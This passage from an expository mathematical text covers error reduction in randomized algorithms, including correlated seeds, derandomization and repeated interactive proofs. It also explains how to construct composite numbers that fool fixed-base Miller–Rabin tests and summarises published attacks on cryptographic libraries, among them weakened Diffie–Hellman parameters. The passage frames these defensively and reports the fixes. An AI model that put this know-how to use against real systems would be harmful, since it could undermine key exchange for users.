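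In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the theorem in this form and points out that it covers more cases than it seems to. By a theorem of de Finetti, any infinite series of runs whose order doesn't affect the probabilities behaves as if a shared cause were drawn first and the runs were independent given that cause. The cause need not be anything a programmer could identify.

Suppose a program draws a seed once, uses it for a set-up step that all the runs share, and then tosses new coins in each run. With nine seeds out of ten, a run is right 80 per cent of the time, and with the tenth only 30 per cent, so the average accuracy is 75 per cent. A second program, which is right 90 per cent of the time with half the seeds and 60 per cent with the other half, has the same average.

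When a shared cause produces the correlation, the covariance of two runs is the variance of $p(C)$. That is 0.0225 for both programs, so both have a correlation of $0.0225/0.1875 = 0.12$, and the effective number of votes tends to 8.3 for both. Their errors are nevertheless quite different:

| Runs | New seed for every run | Shared seed, accuracy 90% or 60% | Shared seed, one in ten bad |
|---|---|---|---|
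| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 12.3% | 10.3% |
| 101 | 1 in 31 million | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 10% |

After eleven runs the program with the bad seed is slightly more accurate, but it hardly improves after that. The other program eventually reaches a low error rate, but slowly, because half the time it is voting with runs that are only 60 per cent accurate. It needs 677 runs to guarantee an error of one in a million, compared with 97 for independent runs that are 75 per cent accurate.

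Drawing a new seed for every run removes the problem, since a bad seed then affects only one run. If repeating the set-up for every run is impractical, a few seeds are still much better than one. Suppose the user draws eleven seeds, takes a majority vote over 101 runs with each, and takes the majority of the eleven results. If each result is wrong with probability 0.1, the final answer is wrong about once in 3,400 times. A majority vote over all 1,111 runs with a single seed would be wrong one time in ten.

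The floor applies to majority voting, and someone who knew how accurate the good and bad seeds were could sometimes get below it. In the example with one bad seed in ten, when the correct answer is yes, about 80 per cent of the votes are yes with a good seed and 30 per cent with a bad one. When the correct answer is no, those figures are 20 and 70 per cent. A long vote with 70 per cent yes therefore indicates a bad seed and a correct answer of no. But this inference requires knowing the accuracies almost exactly, and a user who knew that much about the bad seeds would probably avoid them.

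A random input is also a shared cause of error, because every run receives the same input. The floor on the error rate is then the proportion of inputs on which a single run is more likely to be wrong than right. This is why the program that fails on one input in six could never score above 83 per cent.

In some statistical models of correlated errors, the error rate always has a floor above zero. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each AI model in a group errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls too low, and that all the models share part of that score. If each model is right 75 per cent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.1, their formula gives a floor of 1.6 per cent, even with the best possible way of combining the answers. Any positive correlation gives a floor, because the shared part is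 normally distributed and so always has some chance of being low enough to make most of the models err. Whether real AI models have such a floor has to be measured.

### Inputs chosen to fit the coins

So far the input has been independent of the coins, but the guarantee also fails if someone can predict the coins and then choose the input. Fixing the coins in advance means using only a few columns of the table of inputs and coin strings, and some row may well have a cross in all of them.

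The Miller–Rabin test has many such rows. Suppose a program always uses the base 2. The number 2,047 is composite, since it equals $23 \times 89$, and dividing $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ by 2,047 leaves a remainder of 1. The test computes $2^{1023}$, which also leaves a remainder of 1 because 1,023 is a multiple of 11, so 2,047 passes every time the program runs the test. A random base would show that it is composite with probability at least 3/4.

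Adding more fixed bases only makes the bad numbers larger. Cook (2019), in *Testing for primes less than a quintillion*, checks that

$$3{,}825{,}123{,}056{,}546{,}413{,}051 = 149{,}491 \times 747{,}451 \times 34{,}233{,}211$$

passes for each of the eleven primes from 2 to 31, and fails for 37. Jiang and Deng proved that no smaller composite passes for even the first nine primes, so for numbers below this one a test with nine fixed bases is always right and needs no coins at all. *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases* (2015) extends the search for the smallest exceptions to the first twelve and thirteen primes. Cryptographic numbers are hundreds of digits long and lie far outside these ranges.

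People can also construct exceptions of any size for a list of their choice. Arnault (1995), in *Rabin-Miller primality test*, computed composites that pass for the fixed bases in ScratchPad, a computer algebra system of the time. In the same year Arnault published a more general method, which Albrecht and colleagues explain and extend. In a simple case it builds $n$ from three primes $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and which meet two requirements:

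1. For each prime factor, $q_i-1$ divides $n-1$. This makes $n$ a Carmichael number, the kind that defeats Fermat's test.
2. No base $a$ on the list is a square modulo any of the three primes, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as $a$.

Such a number passes for every base on the list. Both $n-1$ and $q_i-1$ are twice an odd number, so $m = (n-1)/2$ is an odd multiple of $(q_i-1)/2$. By Euler's criterion, if $a$ is not a square modulo the prime $q_i$, then $a^{(q_i-1)/2}$ leaves a remainder of $-1$ when divided by $q_i$. An odd power of $-1$ is $-1$, so $a^m$ leaves $-1$ as well. This is true for all three primes, and therefore for their product $n$. The Miller–Rabin test computes $a^m$ first, and $n$ passes if the remainder is $-1$.

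Finding such primes by trial and error would take too long for a long list of bases, since a given base is a square modulo about half of all primes. Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity shortens the search, because it implies that whether a prime base $a$ is a square modulo a prime $q$ depends only on the remainder of $q$ when divided by $4a$. The second requirement therefore becomes a list of permitted remainders. Arnault sets $q_2 = k_2(q_1-1)+1$ and $q_3 = k_3(q_1-1)+1$ for two chosen numbers $k_2$ and $k_3$, which turns both requirements into conditions on the remainders of $q_1$ alone. The Chinese remainder theorem merges these into a single condition, and a computer then tries values of $q_1$ that satisfy it until $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are all prime.

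Arnault used this against the program Maple, which tested with the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. With $k_2=13$ and $k_3=41$, $q_1$ must leave a remainder of 827,443 when divided by 4,924,920. The 59th number of this form, 286,472,803, gives three primes whose 29-digit product Maple accepted as prime. Cook's example has the same structure, since 747,450 is 5 times 149,490 and 34,233,210 is 229 times 149,490.

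Longer lists of bases require larger composites, but the method still works well. PrimePages' *307* (2022) credits Arnault with a composite that passes for every base below 307. *Ours goes to 211* (2026) constructs composites that pass the Solovay–Strassen test, an older test related to Miller–Rabin, by multiplying together composites that already pass it. Its best example passes for all bases up to 211.

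### Attacks on real libraries

Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in more than a dozen cryptographic libraries and tried to construct composites that each would accept. These are some of their results for the versions of 2018:

| Library | How it chose its bases | Size of the composite | How often it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibTomMath | the first primes in order, up to 256 of them | 7,023 bits | always |
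| Cryptlib | the first primes in order, up to 100 of them | about 2,300 bits | always |
| JSBN | at random from the primes below 1,000 | 4,279 bits | always |
| Mini-GMP | values of $x^2+x+41$ for $x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ | 2,960 bits | always, up to 101 rounds |
| GMP | from a generator with a fixed starting state | 1,024 bits | always, up to 15 rounds |
| Go before version 1.8 | from a generator seeded with the number under test | 1,024 bits | always, up to 13 rounds |
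| OpenSSL | at random, but with only two rounds | 2,048 bits | 1 time in 16 |

JSBN, a JavaScript library, shows that random choices are not enough by themselves. Its coins can only pick one of 168 primes, and the composite passes for all of them, so even perfectly fresh coins would not help. The Miller–Rabin bound limits non-witnesses to a quarter of *all* possible bases, but doesn't limit their proportion on a short list. A run on this input is never right, so the second condition given earlier fails and no number of rounds can help.

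GMP's bases were harder to exploit because they changed with the number being tested. They looked random for each new number, so even a composite of the kind most likely to pass had only about a $4^{-15}$ chance, or one in a billion, of passing 15 rounds. But anyone could compute the bases in advance, so an attacker could try composites in private until one passed, then reuse it as often as they liked. Albrecht and colleagues made this search about 50 times faster by considering only numbers of a special form. The search took 33,885 core-hours, or about 39 hours on 872 processor cores. GMP recommended at least 15 rounds, and its documentation stated that the error was below $4^{-15}$.

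More rounds help here, unlike with a fixed list, because each one adds a little work for the user but makes the attacker's search four times as long. At 40 rounds, the same search would take about four million billion core-years. If the attacker could not predict the bases, searching in private would not help, and even the composite that now always passes would be caught in all but one case in a billion.

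OpenSSL's bases were unpredictable, but it chose the number of rounds from a table meant for random candidates, which gives two rounds for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. Albrecht and colleagues used composites of the form $(2x+1)(4x+1)$, where $x$ is odd and both factors are prime. These have as many non-witnesses as the theorem allows. For example, $x=9$ gives $19 \times 37 = 703$, which passes for 162 of its 702 bases. Large numbers of this form pass two rounds with a probability very close to the worst case of 1/16, while the documentation gave a failure rate of $2^{-80}$.

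Accepting a composite can be dangerous in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret over a public channel. They use public numbers that often come from a server or a published standard, and security depends on one of these having a large prime factor. For the library Botan, Albrecht and colleagues built a 160-bit composite with three prime factors of about 50 bits each. An eavesdropper could then recover the secret with about $2^{28}$ operations, which take seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer. A prime of that size would require about $2^{80}$ operations. Botan's weaker check ran six rounds and accepted the composite one time in 4,096, but an attacker can keep trying if an application silently rejects bad numbers and lets the sender try again. OpenSSL's test was also weak, but it required Diffie–Hellman numbers to meet an extra condition, and the researchers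 knew no way to meet it with a useful composite.

Several libraries changed their tests in response. WolfSSL, which had inherited LibTomMath's fixed list, switched to pseudorandom bases. Botan increased its number of rounds and added the Lucas test, which relies on a different property of primes. LibTomMath's developers planned to adopt the Baillie–PSW test, which combines a Lucas test with one Miller–Rabin round in base 2. GMP and Cryptlib had not changed their tests when the paper appeared.

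Baillie–PSW was also the paper's main recommendation, although it uses no randomness. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, and there is none below $2^{64}$. But no theorem rules one out, and Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many exist. The test is safe against an attacker only as long as nobody knows how to construct such a composite. With enough unpredictable bases, Miller–Rabin has a provably small error probability on every input.

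OpenSSL took the second route in version 3.0, when it adopted a test from Massimo and Paterson's *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing* (2020). The test takes only the number itself, so a programmer cannot ask for too few rounds. It errs with probability at most $2^{-128}$ on any input, and it was 17 per cent faster than OpenSSL's default test at the time on random odd 1,024-bit numbers. A high number of rounds adds little time on such inputs because most of them are composite and fail early. According to OpenSSL's *BN_GENERATE_PRIME(3ssl)*, a manual page from August 2026, the test now runs at least 64 rounds, and at least 128 for numbers above 2,048 bits. BoringSSL, Google's version of the library, still lets programmers choose the number of rounds. Its *Split BN_prime_checks into two constants for generation and validation* gives them one setting for candidates they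 generated at random and another for numbers someone else supplied.

### Checking where the coins came from

The reliability of a repeated test can depend on who chose the input. GMP's predictable bases pose little risk to a user who draws candidate primes at random, because nobody chose the candidates to pass the test with those bases. If the number came from a stranger, even the worst-case bound holds only if the stranger could not predict the bases.

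When the program draws its coins also matters. A seed written into the source code is fixed before any input is chosen, so someone can construct an input on which it fails. A seed drawn once at the start of a session may be secret and perfectly random, but every run in that session shares it. Rerunning the vote with the same seed won't reveal that the seed is bad. A better check is to take votes on questions with known answers, using a new seed for each vote, and measure how much the share of right answers varies from vote to vote. In the example with one bad seed in ten, the variance for votes of 101 runs is 13 times as large as for independent runs.

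Finally, someone can learn the coins even if nobody publishes them. Go's old test derived its seed from the number being tested, so whoever supplied the number also knew the seed. Programmers who want reproducible results can have the program draw a new, unpredictable seed for each run after the input arrives, and log it. They can then replay every run exactly, and nobody can choose an input based on the seed its run will use.

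## Getting by with fewer random bits

A majority vote over 249 runs of an algorithm that tosses 1,000 coins per run uses 249,000 random bits if every run draws its own. Far fewer are enough if the runs share their randomness in a suitable way. The table compares independent runs with two ways of sharing, for an algorithm that uses $r$ random bits per run and has gap $d$. The last two columns show what each method requires for an error of at most one in a million when a single run is right with probability 2/3 and $r$ is 1,000.

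| How $t$ runs get their coins | Random bits | Bound on the vote's error | Runs needed | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $tr$ | $e^{-2td^2}$ | 249 | 249,000 |
| Pairwise independently | $2r$ | $1/(4td^2)$ | 9 million | 2,000 |
| From a walk on an expander graph, ten steps between runs | $r+30(t-1)$ | $e^{-1.09\,td^2}$ | 453 | 14,560 |

### Pairwise independent coins

If every pair of runs is independent, all the covariances are zero, and the number of right runs has variance $tp(1-p)$, as it does for fully independent runs. The vote fails only if the number of right runs is at least $td$ below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most

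$$\frac{tp(1-p)}{(td)^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{td^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4td^2}.$$

The last step holds because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4. For $p=2/3$ the gap is 1/6, so the error is at most $9/t$. Using the exact variance of 2/9 improves this slightly, to the $8/t$ given earlier.

To produce such coins, draw two random strings $a$ and $b$ of $r$ bits each, and give run $i$ the string

$$c_i = a + i\,b.$$

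The arithmetic takes place in a finite field with $2^r$ elements, where each string counts as a number and we can divide by anything except zero. Remainders modulo a prime behave the same way. Modulo 7, for example, $a=3$ and $b=2$ give runs 0 to 6 the values 3, 5, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1. For any two different runs $i$ and $j$ and any two strings $c_i$ and $c_j$, exactly one choice of $a$ and $b$ gives those strings to those runs, because $b$ must be $(c_i-c_j)/(i-j)$ and $a$ must be $c_i - ib$. All pairs of strings are therefore equally likely, as if we had drawn the two strings separately.

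Any two strings determine $a$ and $b$, and hence all the other strings, so three runs are not independent and the exponential bound doesn't apply. With probability $2^{-r}$, $b$ is zero and every run uses the same coins. Replacing the straight line with a polynomial that has $k$ random coefficients makes any $k$ runs independent. This takes $kr$ random bits, and for a fixed even $k$ the error falls roughly as $1/t^{k/2}$.

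Another compromise is to take the majority answer within each of several batches, then the majority of those answers. The majority answer from a batch of 80 pairwise independent runs is wrong at most one time in ten. The majority over 28 such batches, each with its own $a$ and $b$, is wrong less than one time in a million. This takes 2,240 runs and 56,000 random bits.

### Walks on an expander graph

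An expander is a graph in which every vertex has only a few neighbours, yet a random walk soon spreads over the whole graph. This one has $2^r$ vertices, one for each string of $r$ coin flips. The program uses $r$ random bits to pick its first vertex, then repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, running the algorithm with the string at each vertex it visits. The number of random bits needed for each move depends on the number of neighbours, not on $r$.

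The graph is much too large to store, so the program needs a rule for computing neighbours. Gabber and Galil analysed one, based on a construction by Margulis, that uses only simple arithmetic. Split the string into two halves and read them as numbers $x$ and $y$. The eight neighbours of $(x,y)$ are

$$(x\pm 2y,\;y),\quad (x\pm(2y+1),\;y),\quad (x,\;y\pm 2x),\quad (x,\;y\pm(2x+1)),$$

with all results reduced modulo $2^{r/2}$. Choosing one of eight neighbours takes three bits.

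A number $\lambda$ below 1 measures how quickly a walk on the graph spreads. If a function on the vertices has average zero, replacing its value at each vertex with the average over the neighbours multiplies its root mean square by at most $\lambda$. For this graph $\lambda$ is at most $5\sqrt2/8$, or about 0.88. Taking ten steps between runs lowers this bound to about 0.29 and uses 30 random bits per run.

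To see why the error falls exponentially, suppose that "yes" is conclusive and that a proportion $\mu$ of the strings miss a true yes. Let $f$ be 1 on those strings and 0 on the others, and write $f=\mu+g$, where $g$ has average zero and mean square $\mu(1-\mu)$. Averaging over neighbours leaves the constant $\mu$ unchanged and shrinks $g$. The probability that two successive runs both miss is therefore at most

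$$\mu^2+\lambda\mu(1-\mu) = \mu\,\big(\mu+\lambda(1-\mu)\big).$$

Two independent runs would both miss with probability $\mu^2$. A similar calculation shows that each further run multiplies the bound by the same factor, $\mu+\lambda(1-\mu)$, which is less than 1. If $\mu$ is 1/2 and $r$ is 1,000, then 31 runs, with ten steps between consecutive runs, reduce the error to one in a million using 1,900 random bits. Reaching the same error with independent runs would take 20 runs and 20,000 bits.

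For two-sided error, León and Perron proved in 2004 that the vote errs with probability at most

$$e^{-2td^2(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound with $t$ multiplied by $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. On a walk, two runs $k$ moves apart have correlation at most $\lambda^k$, so distant runs are nearly uncorrelated. Summing these correlations shows that the effective number of votes is at least $t(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which keeps growing with $t$, whereas it has an upper limit when every two runs have the same positive correlation. With ten steps between runs, each run is worth a little more than half an independent one.

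### One string for every input

If the error is small enough, a single string of coin flips can give the right answer on every input of a given length. Adleman proved this in 1978 for one-sided error, and Bennett and Gill extended it to two-sided error.

In the earlier table, the rows are inputs, the columns are coin strings, and crosses mark wrong answers. Inputs of $n$ bits give $2^n$ rows. If an algorithm is right with probability 2/3 on every input, we can replace it with a majority vote over $13n$ independent runs. By Hoeffding's bound, the vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-13n/18}$, which is less than $2^{-n}$. In the table for this vote, each row therefore has crosses in less than a $2^{-n}$ fraction of its columns. The $2^n$ rows together have fewer crosses than there are columns, so at least one column has no crosses. The string for that column gives the right answer on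 every input of length $n$.

This argument uses the fact that the probability that a random string fails on at least one input is at most the sum of its probabilities of failing on each input (the union bound). Every problem in BPP therefore has polynomial-size circuits, since a circuit for inputs of length $n$ can have the good string built in.

The theorem gives no method for finding the string. Checking a candidate directly requires trying it on all $2^n$ inputs and knowing the right answers. Each input length may need a different string. When the error is only just below $2^{-n}$, nearly every string may fail on some input.

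More runs remove the last difficulty. For the Miller–Rabin test on 1,024-bit numbers, 40 random bases miss any given composite with probability at most $2^{-80}$. But there are $2^{1022}$ odd numbers of that length, so the union bound doesn't guarantee that the same 40 bases work for all of them. Suppose someone instead draws 600 random 2,048-bit numbers once and uses their remainders modulo $n$ as the bases for testing each $n$. The probability that at least one 1,024-bit composite passes with all 600 is below $2^{-170}$. The list could then be published, and there would almost certainly be no such composite for an attacker to find.

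The libraries with fixed lists failed because their bases were small primes, whose structure Arnault's method exploits. A list that looks random is also unsafe if an attacker supplied it. The attacker could start from a composite that passes the test for a quarter of all bases and pick all 600 bases from that quarter. So a fixed string is safe if it was drawn at random, with enough runs to cover every input, but Adleman's theorem gives no guarantee for a string chosen any other way.

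### Lautemann's formula

Lautemann used amplification in 1983 to replace random coins with two logical quantifiers, "there exists" and "for all". Write $A(x,s)$ for the statement that the algorithm answers yes on input $x$ with coin string $s$. Suppose that its error is at most $2^{-n}$ and that it uses $m$ coins, where $m$ is polynomial in $n$. As Computational Complexity gives it, the true answer is yes exactly when

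$$\exists z_1,\dots,z_m\;\forall y\quad A(x,z_1\oplus y)\vee\dots\vee A(x,z_m\oplus y).$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and $y$ are strings of $m$ bits, $\vee$ means "or", and $z\oplus y$ is $z$ with its bits flipped wherever $y$ has a 1.

Suppose first that the answer is yes, and choose the $z_i$ at random. For any fixed $y$, the strings $z_i\oplus y$ are random and independent, so the probability that the algorithm answers no on all of them is at most $2^{-nm}$. There are $2^m$ possible values of $y$, so the probability that at least one of them fails is at most $2^{m-nm}$. This is below 1 when $n$ is at least 2, so some choice of the $z_i$ works for every $y$.

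Now suppose that the answer is no. For any choice of the $z_i$, the probability that a random $y$ makes at least one of the $m$ runs answer yes is at most $m2^{-n}$. This is below 1 when $n is large enough, so some $y$ makes the formula false. The few shorter inputs need separate treatment. With an error of 1/3 per run, the second half of the proof would fail, because $m/3$ is more than 1 when there are more than three coins.

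If P equals NP, polynomial-time algorithms can also decide formulas with two quantifiers of this kind, so BPP equals P. A proof that some polynomial-time algorithms need their random bits would therefore prove that P and NP differ. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), there is no good approach to that problem.

### Removing the coins altogether

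The main route to proving that BPP equals P is to turn a hard problem into a source of bits that look random. Pyne and Tell (2026), in *Using Hardness vs Randomness to Design Low-Space Algorithms*, state the standard result, due to Impagliazzo and Wigderson. If some problem solvable in $2^{O(n)}$ steps requires circuits of size $2^{0.01n}$ at every input length, then a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can estimate, to within $1/n$, the proportion of inputs on which any given circuit outputs 1. BPP would then equal P, because a randomized algorithm with its input fixed is a circuit whose input is the coin flips.

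The construction uses the values of the hard function to stretch a seed of $O(\log n)$ bits into as many bits as the algorithm needs. There are only polynomially many seeds, so a program can try them all and take a majority vote. The runs in this vote are far from independent, but if the vote over seeds differed much from a vote over all coin strings, one could use the algorithm to build a small circuit for the hard function, contradicting the assumption.

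Nobody has proved the circuit lower bound. The closest result of 2026 concerns algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. In November, Anthropic proved that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a polynomial that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released a proof of a slightly weaker bound later the same day. According to Computational Complexity, the result implies no such separation for ordinary logical circuits. It does help with the polynomial identity test, because Kabanets and Impagliazzo had shown that a lower bound of this kind gives a deterministic test for circuits of moderate degree that runs in time $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. That is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial.

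OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October does not disprove the assumption. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the faster algorithm behind the refutation applies to satisfiability for formulas with clauses of bounded length, not to NP problems in general. The hard problem in the assumption can be any problem solvable in $2^{O(n)}$ steps.

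For algorithms with very little memory, random bits can be eliminated unconditionally. L is the class of problems that deterministic algorithms solve with memory proportional to $\log n$. RL and BPL are the corresponding classes for polynomial-time algorithms that toss coins, with one-sided and two-sided error respectively. OpenAI's release of October 2026 includes a proof that all three are equal. A program with so little memory has only polynomially many possible states, and its execution is a random walk on the graph of those states. The task is to compute the probability that the walk ends in "yes". Ordinary matrix methods do this quickly but use too much memory. The previous best deterministic method needed memory of order $\log^{3/2} n/\sqrt{\log\log n}$.

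*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the methods in OpenAI's release, describes how the new proof treats the probability as the solution of a system of linear equations and simplifies the system in stages, instead of repeatedly squaring the walk's matrix. Each stage makes the largest entries much smaller while at most doubling the number of active vertices.

Proofs about complexity classes are awkward to write in Lean. Computational Complexity gives the example of Lautemann's formula, where the laborious part is showing that a Turing machine can evaluate the expression after the quantifiers in polynomial time, which no paper would bother to prove. OpenAI nevertheless produced a Lean proof, which according to *What the Machine Invented* covers machines with several tapes that toss fresh coins at each step and halt in polynomial time however the coins land. The Lean version leaves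 out the paper's numerical bounds and its explicit procedure for converting a randomized program into a deterministic one, so it shows that a deterministic program exists but gives no practical way to get one.

In 2026, researchers also replaced some individual randomized algorithms with deterministic ones. Khanna, Putterman and Song, with most of the ideas coming from an OpenAI model, found a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the cheapest networks that connect all the points of a graph. Aaronson notes that only a randomized algorithm had achieved that speed before. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a deterministic method for pairing off two groups of people according to whom each is willing to accept, which runs extremely fast on many parallel processors. The randomized method from the 1980s puts random numbers into a determinant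 and checks whether the result is zero, which is another use of the identity test. OpenAI's release also contains a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

### Miller's test without coins

The Miller–Rabin test began in 1976 as a deterministic test by Miller, whose proof relied on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Rabin chose the bases at random, which removed the need for the hypothesis but introduced a small probability of error. In 1990 Bach showed that, if the hypothesis is true, every odd composite $n$ fails for some base no larger than $2(\ln n)^2$, so trying every base up to this limit settles whether $n$ is prime. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) confirms that the logarithm is the natural one.

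The hypothesis concerns the zeros of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It implies a limit on how far one can count up from 1 before a number breaks a given pattern of squares and non-squares. Suppose that $n$ has two different prime factors $p$ and $q$, and that the same power of 2 divides $p-1$ and $q-1$. If a base is a square modulo $p$ but not modulo $q$, the test's sequence cannot reach $-1$ modulo both primes at the same step, so $n$ fails. If $p-1$ has more factors of 2 than $q-1$, $n$ fails for any base that is not a square modulo $p$. Under the hypothesis, there is always a suitable base no larger than $2(\ln n)^2$. A separate argument covers powers of a single prime.

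Bach's theorem also limits how many bases in a row one of Arnault's composites can pass. The 7,023-bit composite that LibTomMath wrongly accepted as prime passes when the base is any of the first 256 primes, but it must fail for some base below about 47 million.

The hypothesis has now been proved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, documents a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to all Dirichlet L-functions, which was found with Anthropic's model Claude and announced by Levent Alpöge on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein compiled all 17 million lines of the Lean proof, checked it with a second, independently written program, and found no errors. *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* derives the correctness of Miller's test from the hypothesis for quadratic characters alone, which is a special case of this result, so the test is correct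 on every input without any unproved assumption.

Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found an unconditional deterministic primality test in 2002, but even its fastest known variants take time of order $(\ln n)^6$, compared with $(\ln n)^4$ for Miller's test, with fast multiplication and ignoring smaller factors in both cases.

For a 1,024-bit number, $\ln n$ is about 710, so Bach's limit is about 1,008,000. Only the prime bases up to this limit are necessary, about 79,000 of them, because the smallest base with the required pattern is always prime. Most composites fail at the first base, but a prime must be tested with all of them. If each base takes a millisecond, proving that a number is prime takes about 79 seconds, while testing forty random bases takes 0.04 seconds and leaves a tiny chance of error.

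## Repeating an interactive proof with one prover

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows a suitable renaming can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing it down. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic means ruling out every renaming, and graphs with 20 vertices have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof for such statements at a time when nobody knew of short written ones. It works like the test with the coloured balls. For two graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$ with the same vertices, one round goes as follows:

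1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose $b=0$ or $b=1$, and draws a random renaming of the vertices.
2. The verifier applies the renaming to $G_b$ and sends the resulting graph $H$ to the prover.
3. The prover answers 0 or 1, and the verifier accepts if the answer equals $b$.

Suppose $G_0$ is a hexagon and $G_1$ consists of two separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. But renaming the vertices cannot join the two triangles, so the prover only has to check whether $H$ is connected. Comparing larger graphs may take a lot of computation, but the prover has unlimited computing power. It can therefore always tell which graph $H$ came from, so the completeness is 1.

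If the graphs are isomorphic, a random renaming of $G_0$ has the same distribution as a random renaming of $G_1$. For example, the graphs could be two paths through the vertices 1, 2 and 3, one with vertex 2 in the middle and the other with vertex 3. After scrambling, each vertex is in the middle with probability 1/3, whichever path the verifier chose. $H$ therefore carries no information about $b$, and the prover's answer is right with probability 1/2 whatever its strategy. As with the balls, 20 rounds with fresh coins reduce the probability that every answer is right to about one in a million. The definition of an interactive proof that Goldreich and colleagues use requires the error to shrink faster than any fixed power of the input's length, so the protocol needs more than a single round, and one round per vertex is enough.

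### Fresh coins and hidden coins

If the verifier draws a new renaming in every round but keeps using the first value of $b$, a prover who gives the same answer 20 times passes with probability 1/2. If the values of $b$ repeat every five rounds, the prover has to guess only the first five and can then copy those answers, so the error is 1/32 instead of about one in a million.

If the prover can see the verifier's coins, the soundness error rises to 1, and no number of rounds reduces it. A prover who sees $b$ can repeat it as the answer. A prover who sees the renaming can find $b$ by undoing the renaming on $H$, which gives back one of the two original graphs with its original names. A verifier that computed its coins from the two graphs, as Go's old primality test computed its bases from the number under test, would have this flaw.

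In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages are just its coin tosses. The prover sees each toss only after committing to its earlier answers, which makes cheating difficult. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that anything provable with private coins in some number of messages is also provable with public coins in two more. This requires a different protocol, because publishing the coins of the graph protocol would break it. Without coins, interaction adds nothing, since the prover could work out the verifier's questions in advance and write down the whole conversation. Goldreich and colleagues note that a deterministic verifier can therefore handle only problems in NP.

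### One copy after another

In sequential repetition, the verifier plays $k$ copies of a protocol in turn and accepts only if every copy accepts. Let $s$ be the soundness error of one copy. The probability that a cheating prover passes all of them is

$$\Pr[\text{copy 1 accepts}] \cdot \Pr[\text{copy 2 accepts} \mid \text{copy 1 accepted}] \cdots \Pr[\text{copy } k \text{ accepts} \mid \text{all earlier copies accepted}].$$

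No factor is larger than $s$. The prover's strategy for copy $i$ may depend on everything that happened before, including the verifier's old coins, but once that history is fixed, it is a strategy for a single copy. The verifier's coins for copy $i$ are independent of the history, so the strategy succeeds with probability at most $s$. This bound holds for every history and therefore for the average over histories, so the product is at most $s^k$.

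The verdicts need not be independent. For example, a prover could lose on purpose after winning twice. The proof only needs an upper limit on each factor.

Sequential repetition is slow because each message has to wait for the one before, and 20 copies of the graph protocol take 40 messages. Parallel repetition sends all the first messages together, then all the second messages, and so on, so the same 20 copies take two combined messages. For cryptographic protocols on a network, the number of rounds is often the main source of delay.

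### All copies at once

The verifier still tosses separate coins for each copy and handles each copy independently. But the single prover sees all $k$ challenges before answering any of them, so its answer in one copy can depend on the challenge in another.

In the graph protocol this is harmless, because the scrambled graphs contain no information about the hidden bits. In other protocols, it can make the verdicts depend on each other. Suppose that the verifier sends a random bit, and that the prover can defend a false statement if the bit is 1 but not if it is 0. One copy has soundness error $s = 1/2$. In two parallel copies, the prover could look at both bits and deliberately fail both copies unless both bits are 1. The verdicts then always agree, although the bits are independent. Given that the first copy accepted, the second accepts with probability 1, which is more than $s$, so the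 proof for sequential repetition does not apply. The prover still passes both copies with probability only 1/4, which is $s^2$.

That is no accident, as Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, shows with a proof that treats the protocol as a game. Draw a tree whose branches are the possible messages, with one leaf for each complete conversation together with the verifier's coins. Then give every point of the tree a value, working back from the leaves:

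- A leaf has value 1 if the verifier accepts there and 0 otherwise.
- Where the verifier sends the next message, the value is the average over the possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.
- Where the prover sends the next message, the value is the largest value among the possible messages.

The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. For a false statement, it is at most $s$.

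The game with $k$ parallel copies has a tree too, and each point of it corresponds to $k$ points $v_1,\dots,v_k$ of the small tree, one for each copy. The claim is that

$$\text{value}(v_1,\dots,v_k) = \text{value}(v_1) \cdots \text{value}(v_k).$$

The claim holds at the leaves because all copies must accept, and a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1. If the claim holds after the next message, it also holds before it. When the verifier moves, the messages in the $k$ copies are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. When the prover moves, it can choose the $k$ messages separately, and maximizing each factor maximizes a product of non-negative numbers. The value at the root is therefore the product of the $k$ single values, which is at most $s^k$, and the prover gains nothing by looking at the other copies.

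Like the majority-vote proof, this proof uses fresh coins in the verifier's step. It also works when the $k$ copies concern different false statements.

### When an honest prover sometimes fails

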